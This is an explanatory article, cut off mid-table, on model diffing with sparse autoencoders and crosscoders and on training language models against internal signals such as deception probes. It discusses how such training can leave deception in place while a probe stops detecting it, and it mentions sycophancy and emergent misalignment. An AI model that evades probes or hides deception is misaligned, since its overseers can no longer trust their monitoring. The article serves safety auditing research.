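# Model diffing with crosscoders: auditing what training on internal signals changed

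## Features, dictionaries and the comparison of two checkpoints

Model diffing is the study of what a round of training changed inside a neural network. An analyst takes a checkpoint, or saved version, of the network from before the training (the starting model) and one from after it (the trained model), runs both on the same text and compares what happens inside them. Most of this work is on large language models, and much of its appeal is its use in safety auditing.

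When a developer has trained a model further, perhaps to stop it from misleading users, and its answers look better, an auditor has to determine whether the unwanted behaviour is gone or just no longer appears in the tests. More tests are of limited help because people write them for failures they have already thought of. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree) in April 2025. Comparing it with the previous version might have flagged the change before release, though this is conjecture. Studying the trained model alone isn't enough either. Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that methods built to explain one checkpoint cannot support claims about what changed between two.

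Better outputs can be misleading. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Its score rose from 5% to 17.5%, but an answer counted only if it was both correct and in the required format. When the researchers ignored the format, accuracy changed much less, so most of the early improvement was in formatting. They could discover this because they had a second way to grade the answers. An auditor worried about deception usually doesn't have one, which is why it helps to look inside the model.

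### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it passes a long list of numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. This running list is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. An activation is a vector, which is a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

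The individual numbers in an activation vector seldom mean anything by themselves. Researchers mostly work from the hypothesis that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, called a feature. If two features with directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ are present at strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, they contribute $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$ to the activation. In an old example from word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

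A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model needs to represent far more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, the network also represented the extra ones, using directions that overlapped. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because one active feature makes others with overlapping directions appear slightly active too. In a high-dimensional space, a great many directions are nearly at right angles, so the interference stays tolerable as long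 as few features are active together.

Elhage and colleagues were cautious about generalising from toy networks. They also found "feature" hard to define, and considered three working definitions without firmly committing to any. This matters for an audit because two analysts who define a feature differently can compare the same pair of checkpoints and disagree about how many features are new.

### Sparse autoencoders

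If a model stores features in superposition, the usual tool for separating them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns a dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. The dictionary's entries are called latents. Many papers also call them features, but it helps to keep the terms distinct because a latent is something the SAE learned and may not match a direction the model uses.

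Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard recipe. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$, an encoder computes how strongly each latent $i$ fires:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights and a learned offset, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the latents' decoder vectors $\mathbf{d}_i$, plus a constant vector $\mathbf{b}$:

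$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all of these to minimise, on average over many activations,

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on every latent that fires, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector, $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, because otherwise the SAE could shrink every $f_i$ and stretch every $\mathbf{d}_i$ to compensate, which would reduce the penalty to almost zero without changing the reconstruction.

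Suppose each of a model's activations is a pair of numbers, and the dictionary has three latents, A, B and C. The constant vector is zero, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the activation is (3.2, 3.8).

| Latent | Encoder weights | Offset | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| B | (−2, 1) | 0 | −2.6 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| C | (1, 1) | −2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | (0.6, 0.8) |

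Only C fires, and the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and the penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, for a total of 0.58. The dictionary could also reconstruct the activation exactly, as 3.2 of A plus 3.8 of B, but the penalty would then be 0.1 × 7 = 0.70. Training therefore favours using C alone, despite the small error.

That is usually what an analyst wants, but the loss rewards a sparse description, which may not be the true one. Even if the model had represented the concepts behind A and B together on this token, the SAE would still activate C.

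Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the middle layer of Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They chose the residual stream partly because it required less compute, and the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired per token, and in the largest dictionary about 65% of the latents never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% was therefore not captured, and an audit of the latents would miss a change hidden there.

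### What a latent stands for, and whether it matters

An SAE learns directions without labels, so a person or another model has to supply the labels. The common method is to collect the texts on which a latent fires most strongly and look for what they share. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet fired most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about a thousand activating examples matched the label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Examples with strong activations matched well, and the match got worse as activations weakened.

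*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that a label taken from a latent's top examples describes its strongest activations and may be wrong for most of the others. Strong activations are rare, so most activations of the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent have nothing to do with the bridge. Checking whether a latent fires every time its concept occurs proved even harder.

Testing a latent on contrasting inputs helps make its label more precise. Another latent fired on a misspelt variable name in Python code. Templeton and colleagues found that it also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme and on division by zero, but not on a typo in an English sentence. These results fit the label "errors in code" but not "typos".

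So far this is correlation. To find out whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers intervene while the model runs. Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

with $\alpha$ as the dose. A variant, clamping, fixes a latent at a chosen value. With the bridge latent clamped at ten times its natural maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. With the code-error latent clamped high, it produced an error message for correct code; with the same latent clamped to a large negative value, it predicted the output that a buggy program would have given without the bug. Ablation is the removal of a latent's contribution, $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$, at the tokens where the latent fires.

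Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour needs it. Du and colleagues took the latents that had grown stronger during the mathematics training and added their directions to the starting model, with no further training. At the best steering strength, the strict score rose from 5% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's, and the share of answers in the required wrapper rose from 9% to 60%. Random directions had no comparable effect, and steering more strongly gave worse results. They also ablated a small group of arithmetic latents, which cut mathematical accuracy substantially, while ablating matched control groups had little effect.

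Steering results need some caution because steering far beyond the natural range pushes activations to values that no ordinary text would produce. This shows what effects a direction can have, but only ablation at natural strengths comes close to showing its existing role in the model.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict one property from activations, such as whether a statement is false. Its score can also serve as a training signal. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known unusual behaviour, so they can check whether an audit method finds it. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase.

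### Reviewing only the changed lines

Programmers face a version of the auditor's problem when they review an update to a large program. They use a "diff" tool, which lists the lines that changed, so they might read 50 lines instead of a million. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of diffing neural networks to OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group, in 2018.

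An early written use of the phrase "model diffing" is in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a November 2019 post about the opinions of the researcher who led that team. The post discusses giving a model feedback on its internal process during training, notes that this could produce a model that only looks transparent, and suggests model diffing as a way for an overseer to follow how the model evolves. It also describes an "auditing game", a forerunner of today's model organisms, in which one researcher secretly modifies a network and another has to identify the modification using only interpretability tools. For example, the first researcher might make the network classify images with both a dog and a cat as rifles.

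*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason to expect a short list of differences. Pretraining, the first and longest phase, builds a model's general knowledge. Fine-tuning, which then turns the model into a usable assistant, typically takes far less compute, so its changes should be limited in scope. The gap in compute was once very large. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek spent 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU hours on post-training, under 0.2%, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

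The premise has weakened since. A year later, the same laboratory reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. Cursor's *Composer* page puts post-training at 85% of all compute for Composer 2.5, a coding model built on another company's open checkpoint. Some of that training may be closer to extended pretraining than to fine-tuning, but the label doesn't make the two checkpoints any easier for an auditor to compare.

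Compute is only a proxy for the amount of internal change, and direct measurements support the premise better. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that activations before and after fine-tuning on example answers still point in nearly the same direction. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of SAE latents. Du and colleagues found substantial change in roughly ten latents, mostly near the model's output. These were modest training runs on fairly small models, so they are weak evidence about a model that received most of its compute after pretraining. A small internal change also doesn't imply a small change in behaviour. In Du and colleagues' study, the strict score rose to three and a half times its earlier value, though only about ten latents changed substantially.

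### Created, suppressed, repurposed

Comparing two checkpoints means looking for three kinds of change. Training may create a feature that the starting model lacked, suppress an existing feature so that it fires less or disappears, or repurpose a feature by keeping its concept but changing its role.

To compare two checkpoints, the analyst must match features across them. Two separately trained SAEs don't allow this directly, because the order of the latents in each is arbitrary, so latent 500 in one has no relation to latent 500 in the other. One remedy is to use a single dictionary for both models. A crosscoder is a dictionary of this kind, in which each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model.

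Creation and suppression are easy to state because they depend only on whether a feature is present. Repurposing requires judging that a feature is still the same feature even though it has changed, and researchers judge sameness in two ways. Under the first, two features are the same if they fire on the same texts, so a repurposed feature keeps its texts and changes its direction. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand latents of this kind when they compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its starting model. They suspected that the trained model was using an old concept "in a new way", but did not investigate further. Under the second, two features are the same if they share a direction, so a repurposed feature keeps its direction and fires on different texts. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that some directions already present in the starting model came to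 fire on harmful instructions in the chat model. Interventions confirmed that these directions mediate the chat model's refusals.

Neither definition covers a possible change in how later layers respond to a feature that keeps its direction and activates on the same texts. Comparing activations at the earlier layer would not detect this change.

The choice of definition can change an audit's conclusion. For example, training might move a model's representation of deception to a direction that an existing probe doesn't detect. An analyst who matches features by direction will report that one feature was suppressed and another created, and may take the suppression as good news, while one who matches them by texts will report a single feature that moved. These ambiguous cases may also be the most common. Earlier studies supposed that fine-tuning mostly shifts and reuses what a model already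 has, though Minder and colleagues judged in 2025 that conclusive evidence was still missing.

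## Training a model on its own internal signals

A developer can use a deception probe to monitor a finished model, and can also feed the probe's score back into training so that the model learns to produce answers or activations that the probe scores as honest. The score is then an internal signal, meaning a quantity computed from the model's activations and used in training.

Training on internal signals is appealing because activations sometimes carry information that the text lacks. An invented detail about a historical figure can read as smoothly as a true one. Checking it may take a web search, while a probe that detects the model's uncertainty takes very little compute to run.

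Training changes a model's weights by following a gradient, which gives the small changes that would most quickly reduce a loss. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an online post in favour of this research, lists several ways to use internals in training. Trainers can add a probe's score to a reward, add it to the loss, or alter the activations during training by removing or adding a direction.

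| Method | What training uses | Where the gradient flows | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score as reward | A probe's score for a finished answer | Through the probability of the answer, not through the probe | Answers that score well |
| Probe penalty | A probe's score for the current activations | Through the probe into the activations and all earlier weights | Activations that score low, and a good fit to the training text |
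| Concept ablation fine-tuning | A direction to remove | Everywhere except along that direction | A good fit to the text without the direction |
| Preventative steering | A direction to add | Along the usual path, starting from shifted activations | A good fit to the text with the direction already supplied |

### A probe's score as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and receives a reward $R$. In the simplest version, the weights $\theta$ then move along

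$$R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer. The reward is only a number that multiplies the gradient. Training gets no information about which change to the activations would have raised it, and has to discover better-scoring answers by trial.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, work out what such a reward should do in the ideal case. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The best possible model under a reward $r$ is then

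$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

To discourage a concept $u$, the trainer replaces $r$ with $r - \lambda s_u$, where $s_u$ is the probe's score. If $s_u$ is close to $\log c_u$, where $c_u$ is the probability that the answer expresses the concept, the penalty divides the old solution by $c_u^{\lambda/\beta}$. With $\lambda = \beta$, the probability of an answer with a 90% chance of expressing the concept falls by a factor of three relative to that of an answer with a 30% chance. This assumes that the score keeps measuring the concept during training.

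The trainer also has to decide whether the probe reads activations from the model being trained or from a frozen copy of the starting model that processes the finished answer. With a frozen copy, the reward depends only on the text, so a change in the trained model's activations affects the reward only if it changes the text. For this reason, *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a frozen copy to train a model that writes practice tasks.

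### Features as Rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, ran the fullest test of a probe as a reward. In *Features as Rewards*, they tried to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, on LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. They also trained four probes on the starting model's activations, using labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search.

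A localisation probe finds the spans of an answer that make a checkable claim, and a classification probe estimates whether each claim is invented. When the classification probe flags a claim, the model gets a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct it. A third probe grades retractions and a fourth grades corrections. On held-out data, the classification probe had an AUC of 0.94, which is the probability that it ranks a random invented claim above a random supported one. The two grading probes each had an AUC of 0.88.

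The reward was the relevant grading probe's score multiplied by two scores from the starting model, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. The grading probes read a frozen copy of the starting model throughout the 360 training steps. Computing rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check every correction.

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations when the trained model runs with the probes alongside it, choosing the best of 32 candidate corrections. The trained model by itself accounts for only 10 of those 58 points. Another 35 come from inserting corrections into the answer as the model writes it, which keeps later sentences from building on an error, and 13 come from repairing individual claims. The starting model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, had about 31% fewer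 hallucinations.

The 10% is the part that matters for an audit, because it is a change in the model itself. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the starting model (63.4 versus 63.6), so the change doesn't come from making fewer claims. Scores on standard benchmarks were also similar, and the largest drop was two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Prasad and colleagues then checked whether the grading probes still worked after training. They used the probes to pick the best of 32 corrections, running them once on the starting model's activations and once on the trained model's. Gemini judged how many errors the chosen corrections fixed or properly retracted, and the results were essentially the same with either model's activations. Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, concludes that changing behaviour was "far easier than changing representations"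 in this setup.

This is good evidence for that setup, since an outside grader confirmed that the behaviour had improved. However, the result comes from a single training seed, and the check covers only how the probes rank candidates, which could remain correct even if all their scores had shifted. Gemini supplied both the probes' labels and the final grades, so a consistent error in Gemini's judgements could affect both, although the researchers audited samples by hand. They also say that longer optimisation might change the result.

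### A penalty with a gradient through the probe

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, put a probe directly into the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(h)$$

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the training text. The second is the probability of toxicity that a frozen probe assigns to the activation $h$. For a linear probe with weights $w$ and output $p$, the gradient of the penalty with respect to the activation is $\lambda\, p(1-p)\, w$. The penalty therefore adjusts every earlier weight to push the activation in the direction opposite to $w$. This is a much more precise training signal than a reward, but it targets the probe's score, and lowering that score reduces toxicity only to the extent that $w$ continues to track toxicity.

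Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on 10,000 toxic online comments, with and without a probe-based penalty. On 100 test prompts, the share of toxic answers rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, a difference of three answers. The probes used in training had an AUC of 0.942 to 0.958 after training with the penalty, compared with 0.974 after training without it. New probes trained on the finished model did about as well as before.

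The same study also tested using a probe only to rank answers. The starting model wrote five answers to each prompt and was then trained to prefer the one with the lowest toxicity score over the one with the highest. Toxicity fell from 23% to 14%, compared with 11% when a text classifier ranked the answers. Probes not used in training still had an AUC of 0.938 after the probe-ranked run, but only 0.866 after the classifier-ranked run. This is the opposite of what we would expect if training with a probe always made probes less accurate. The results are noisy and come from one seed, and the probe ranked the answers before training began, so it was never applied to the model as it changed.

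### Removing a direction during training

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 for training data that teaches both something useful and something unwanted. The method has no score to optimise. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which begins with a model diff. The analyst fine-tunes the model once, compares its activations with the starting model's, and extracts the main directions of difference. A person or another model reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly and picks out the directions that represent the unwanted concept.

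The analyst then fine-tunes the starting model again, this time deleting those directions at chosen layers:

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h$$

The columns of $Q$ are the deleted directions, which are unit vectors at right angles to each other. Deleting the single direction (0.6, 0.8) changes an activation of (5, 0) to (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along that direction. Backpropagation applies the same operation to the gradient, so earlier layers get no gradient to write along the deleted directions. After training, the analyst removes the deletion step, and the model runs normally.

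*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested the same kind of deletion on a 14-billion-parameter model. The training data contained bad advice on a narrow subject, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. Deleting a small set of "persona" directions throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while deleting random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice, so the deletion may have blocked everything the data taught, not just the spread of bad behavior to other subjects.

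Nadaf also removed the directions from the weight updates but not from the activations. This made almost no difference, with 26.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the intervention. The two experiments trained different sets of weights, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that where a trainer applies an intervention can matter as much as which concept it targets.

Other results for ablation are weaker. Across nine training setups, Riché and colleagues found that concept ablation fell short of the best available compromises between keeping a wanted trait and suppressing an unwanted one, though their error bars were wide. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that ablation only modestly reduced the bias that narrow fine-tuning leaves in activations.

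### Adding a direction during training

Preventative steering adds an unwanted trait to a model's activations during fine-tuning so that the weights don't learn it. A persona vector $v$ represents the trait. To obtain one for "evil", for example, researchers average the model's activations on evil answers and subtract its average activations on answers of the opposite character. During fine-tuning, they add $\epsilon v$ to the activation of every token at one layer, and they stop once training ends. The usual explanation is that the vector already supplies the trait needed to fit the data, so the weights need to change less.

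Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured the gradient as a 7-billion-parameter model trained on evil answers. Ordinarily the gradient pushes activations towards the evil vector, but under preventative steering with a dose of $\epsilon = 2$, it pushed them away. A small dose makes the training text easier to predict, but beyond about 0.75 the vector supplies more evil than the data contain, so training pushes activations the other way. The gradient's direction affects how evil the model becomes. When the researchers forced the gradient's component along the vector to point away from evil, without steering, the model scored 0.5 out of 100 for evil after one pass through the data, against 90.0 without the change. Removing that component during preventative steering weakened the protection but didn't eliminate it, so the gradient's direction is only part of the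 mechanism.

Preventative steering at a dose of 2 lowered the final evil score from 91.7 to 33.3. A dose of 9 lowered it to 2.8, but strong doses also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals, a harmless habit in the same data. For hallucination, the method lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

Auditing a model along the same vector used to steer it during training can mislead. In this study, after preventative steering, with the vector removed, the model's activations pointed less towards "evil" than the starting model's had. A monitor that measured only that direction would have shown an improvement over the starting model, even though the steering gave only partial protection and the model still gave evil answers.

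The side effects can also be larger than the intended effect. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, steered three models against hallucination and tested them on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. On one model, the success rate of those requests fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, although its hallucination score stayed above 70%. Much of this drop probably reversed damage from the fine-tuning data, which had weakened refusals. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects, and on one model it raised the success rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed in any of these runs, so a developer checking only those would have missed these side effects.

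### The dispute over using interpretability in training

Many safety researchers object to training a model on its own internal signals. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Wehner and Fritz credit the writer Zvi Mowshowitz with the name "The Most Forbidden Technique" for training against interpretability tools. The objectors argue that interpretability should be a held-out test, because a developer who trains on it can no longer tell whether training worked.

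A reply to *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* explains why internals might deserve more protection than text. Developers who train on behaviour can still inspect the model's written reasoning and, behind that, its activations, but if they train on the activations, they have nothing further back to inspect. The reply also expects laboratories to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it corrupts the signal, which puts the burden of proof in the wrong place.

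The post argues that all training optimises an imperfect proxy, and that nobody has established why training on activations must be off limits when training on behaviour isn't. It also argues that the result depends on the alternatives available to the model. Training tends to take the easiest route to a lower loss. If a good solution is nearly as easy to reach as a bad one, an intervention only has to make the good one slightly easier, and doesn't have to withstand unlimited optimisation pressure.

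Both sides agree that naively passing gradients through a probe teaches a model to fool the probe. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by its chief scientist Thomas McGrath, proposes to avoid "fighting" gradient descent, for instance by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, and to keep separate tools for training and testing. Training would use tools that need little compute, and the final audit would use slower, more powerful ones. McGrath concedes that the separation is incomplete, since many tools rest on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in this kind of training.

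The remaining disagreement is mostly empirical. The post describes a reward that sends no gradient through the probe as less dangerous, but one commenter guesses that it is worse, because what the model learns may carry over to other probes. People also disagree about retraining the probe at intervals. Retraining keeps the signal current, but the post's author fears that it pressures the model to become hard to probe at all. Another commenter sees no reason to expect that if new probes still worked after the model's earlier shifts.

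*Features as Rewards* shows that a well-chosen arrangement can keep working, at least for a while, which is evidence against the claim that every internal signal fails when used for training. It is weaker evidence about deception. A model that is unsure of a claim can easily and honestly satisfy the probe by retracting it. If the rest of training rewards a misleading answer, the model may lose reward by being honest, and there may be no equivalent of a web search to reveal what it did.

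### Three explanations for a falling signal

Suppose a deception probe flags 40 of every 100 answers before training and 3 afterwards. There are three possible explanations:

- **(a) The behaviour is gone.** The model has stopped deceiving, and the probe is still accurate.
- **(b) The behaviour stays and the signal no longer registers it.** Training on the signal has changed the reading but left the deception in place. Experiments have produced this outcome.
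- **(c) Ordinary drift has made the signal stale.** Training has moved the activations for reasons unrelated to the signal, and a probe fitted to the starting model misreads them. The model may or may not still deceive.

The probe raises the same 3 flags in each case. Training might also remove only some of the deception, with the probe missing the rest.

How much a model's activations drift depends on the training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared starting models with versions trained by reinforcement learning and found almost identical activations, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. The starting model's probe lost almost no accuracy on the trained version. For distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's answers, the similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96. The main study excluded the reinforcement-learning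 models because a model that has barely changed can't show whether a probe survives change. The same caution applies to any check that finds a probe still works after training, including the one in *Features as Rewards*.

A signal can also deteriorate when it plays no part in training. In Wehner and Fritz's classifier-ranked run, no probe influenced training, yet the AUC of existing probes fell to 0.866. New probes trained on the finished model did even worse, at 0.770, so toxicity seems to have become harder to detect with any linear probe, not just with the old probes' outdated direction. A developer who had been training on a probe and saw the same decline might easily have mistaken it for (b).

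The most direct way to establish (a) is to test the model with a second measure that training never used. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) trains models using a probe that detects whether an answer relied on a planted hint, then evaluates them with a separate measure to rule out gains that show up only on the probe. For behaviours without a trustworthy second measure, comparing the internals of the starting model, the trained model and a control run might help separate the three.

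## How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder with two inputs and two outputs. It takes one activation from the starting model and one from the trained model, describes the pair with a single sparse code, and rebuilds each activation from that code.

Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in October 2024, initially to follow features through the layers of a single model. A feature often persists through many layers, so SAEs trained on each layer separately learn it repeatedly, while a crosscoder trained on all the layers can represent it once. The same design works when the activations come from two models.

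### From two activations to one code

The analyst runs the same text through both models and saves the activations at one layer, usually a middle one. Each token gives a pair of vectors, $\mathbf{x}^S$ from the starting model and $\mathbf{x}^T$ from the trained model. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model used in much of this research, each vector has 2,304 numbers.

An encoder turns the pair into one number per latent:

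$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i^S \cdot \mathbf{x}^S + \mathbf{w}_i^T \cdot \mathbf{x}^T + b_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i^S$ and $\mathbf{w}_i^T$ are latent $i$'s encoder weights for the two models, and $b_i$ is its offset. Both models contribute to the sum, so a latent may fire because of the starting model's activation, the trained model's, or both.

Each model then has its own decoder:

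$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^S = \mathbf{b}^S + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^S \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^T = \mathbf{b}^T + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^T$$

Both sums use the same strengths $f_i$. Only the decoder vectors $\mathbf{d}_i$ and the constant vectors $\mathbf{b}$ differ between the models, so the analyst looks for the effects of training in these vectors.

For a model this small, Minder and colleagues estimate that it takes about eight hours on one GPU to collect each model's activations and about ten to train a crosscoder.

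### The loss, and why it adds two lengths

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the training loss in its basic form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{m \in \{S,T\}} \|\mathbf{x}^m - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\|\mathbf{d}_i^S\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^T\|\right)\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over the tokens in the training text, and $m$ stands for either model. The two terms and $\lambda$ play the same roles as in the SAE loss, but the errors and the decoder lengths are summed over both models. Researchers call this the L1 loss because the penalty grows in proportion to how strongly each latent fires. Later crosscoders often use other sparsity rules.

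A crosscoder is nearly the same as an ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end, which for Gemma 2 2B would be one vector of 4,608 numbers. The SAE's penalty would multiply $f_i$ by the length of the joined decoder vector, $\sqrt{\|\mathbf{d}_i^S\|^2 + \|\mathbf{d}_i^T\|^2}$, whereas the crosscoder's penalty multiplies it by the sum of the two decoder vectors' lengths, $\|\mathbf{d}_i^S\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^T\|$.

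Suppose a latent's decoder vector has length 1.9 for the trained model and 0.1 for the starting model. The crosscoder's penalty uses the sum of these lengths, and shrinking the shorter vector to zero reduces that sum from 2.0 to 1.9. The length of the two vectors concatenated would fall only from about 1.903 to 1.9, a reduction 38 times smaller. As the shorter vector shrinks, the sum also keeps falling at a constant rate, while the concatenated length falls more and more slowly. So if a vector hardly helps to rebuild the starting model's activations, crosscoder training shrinks it to zero, and the latent then belongs only to the trained model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that a penalty on the concatenated length doesn't produce such latents.

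This has two drawbacks. Lindsey and colleagues found that using the joined length instead gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. The pressure towards zero can also remove a vector that the starting model uses weakly, which is one reason some latents are wrongly identified as belonging to only one model.

### The decoder norm ratio and the cosine

After training the crosscoder, the analyst takes two measurements of each latent. The decoder norm ratio is the trained model's share of the total decoder length, and the cosine compares the directions of the two decoder vectors:

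$$r_i = \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^T\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i^S\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^T\|} \qquad\qquad \cos_i = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i^S \cdot \mathbf{d}_i^T}{\|\mathbf{d}_i^S\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_i^T\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite.

| Decoder norm ratio | Cosine | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Uninformative | Training created the feature |
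| Near 0 | Uninformative | Training suppressed the feature |
| Near 0.5 | Near 1 | Both models share the feature, unchanged |
| Near 0.5 | Low or negative | Training repurposed the feature: same texts, new direction |
| Between 0.5 and either end | Near 1 | Training amplified or weakened the feature |

The cosine is not very informative for a model-only latent because one of the latent's vectors is almost zero, so that vector's direction is mostly noise.

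If a deception probe's score has fallen, a ratio near 0 for the deception latent would suggest that the model has stopped representing deception. A ratio near 0.5 with a low cosine could mean either evasion of the probe or ordinary drift, and the analyst would need a control run to tell which had happened.

A commenter on an early replication pointed out that a ratio near 0 can also mean that training made a feature active on every token. The crosscoder can then represent the feature in the trained model's constant vector $\mathbf{b}^T$ without increasing the sparsity penalty, which makes the latent look start-only. The analyst may conclude that training suppressed the feature when it actually switched the feature on permanently. Comparing the two constant vectors would be an easy check for this.

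A crosscoder gives each latent one firing strength for both models, so a latent can show that a feature was repurposed only if the feature still fires on the same texts and has changed direction. If a feature keeps its direction but fires on different texts after training, the crosscoder may represent it as two latents, one start-only and one trained-only. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of start-only and trained-only latents with nearly parallel decoder vectors in one crosscoder, and about 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts. They acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a feature that training created from an old feature with a new firing pattern.

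### A worked example

In a small example, two models each have activations made of two numbers, and the crosscoder has two latents, P and Q. The constant vectors are zero and $\lambda$ is 0.1. On one token, the starting model's activation is (5, 0) and the trained model's is (4, 7).

| Latent | Encoder weights, starting model | Encoder weights, trained model | Offset | Decoder vector, starting model | Decoder vector, trained model |
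|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.5, 0) | (0.75, 0) | −0.5 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |
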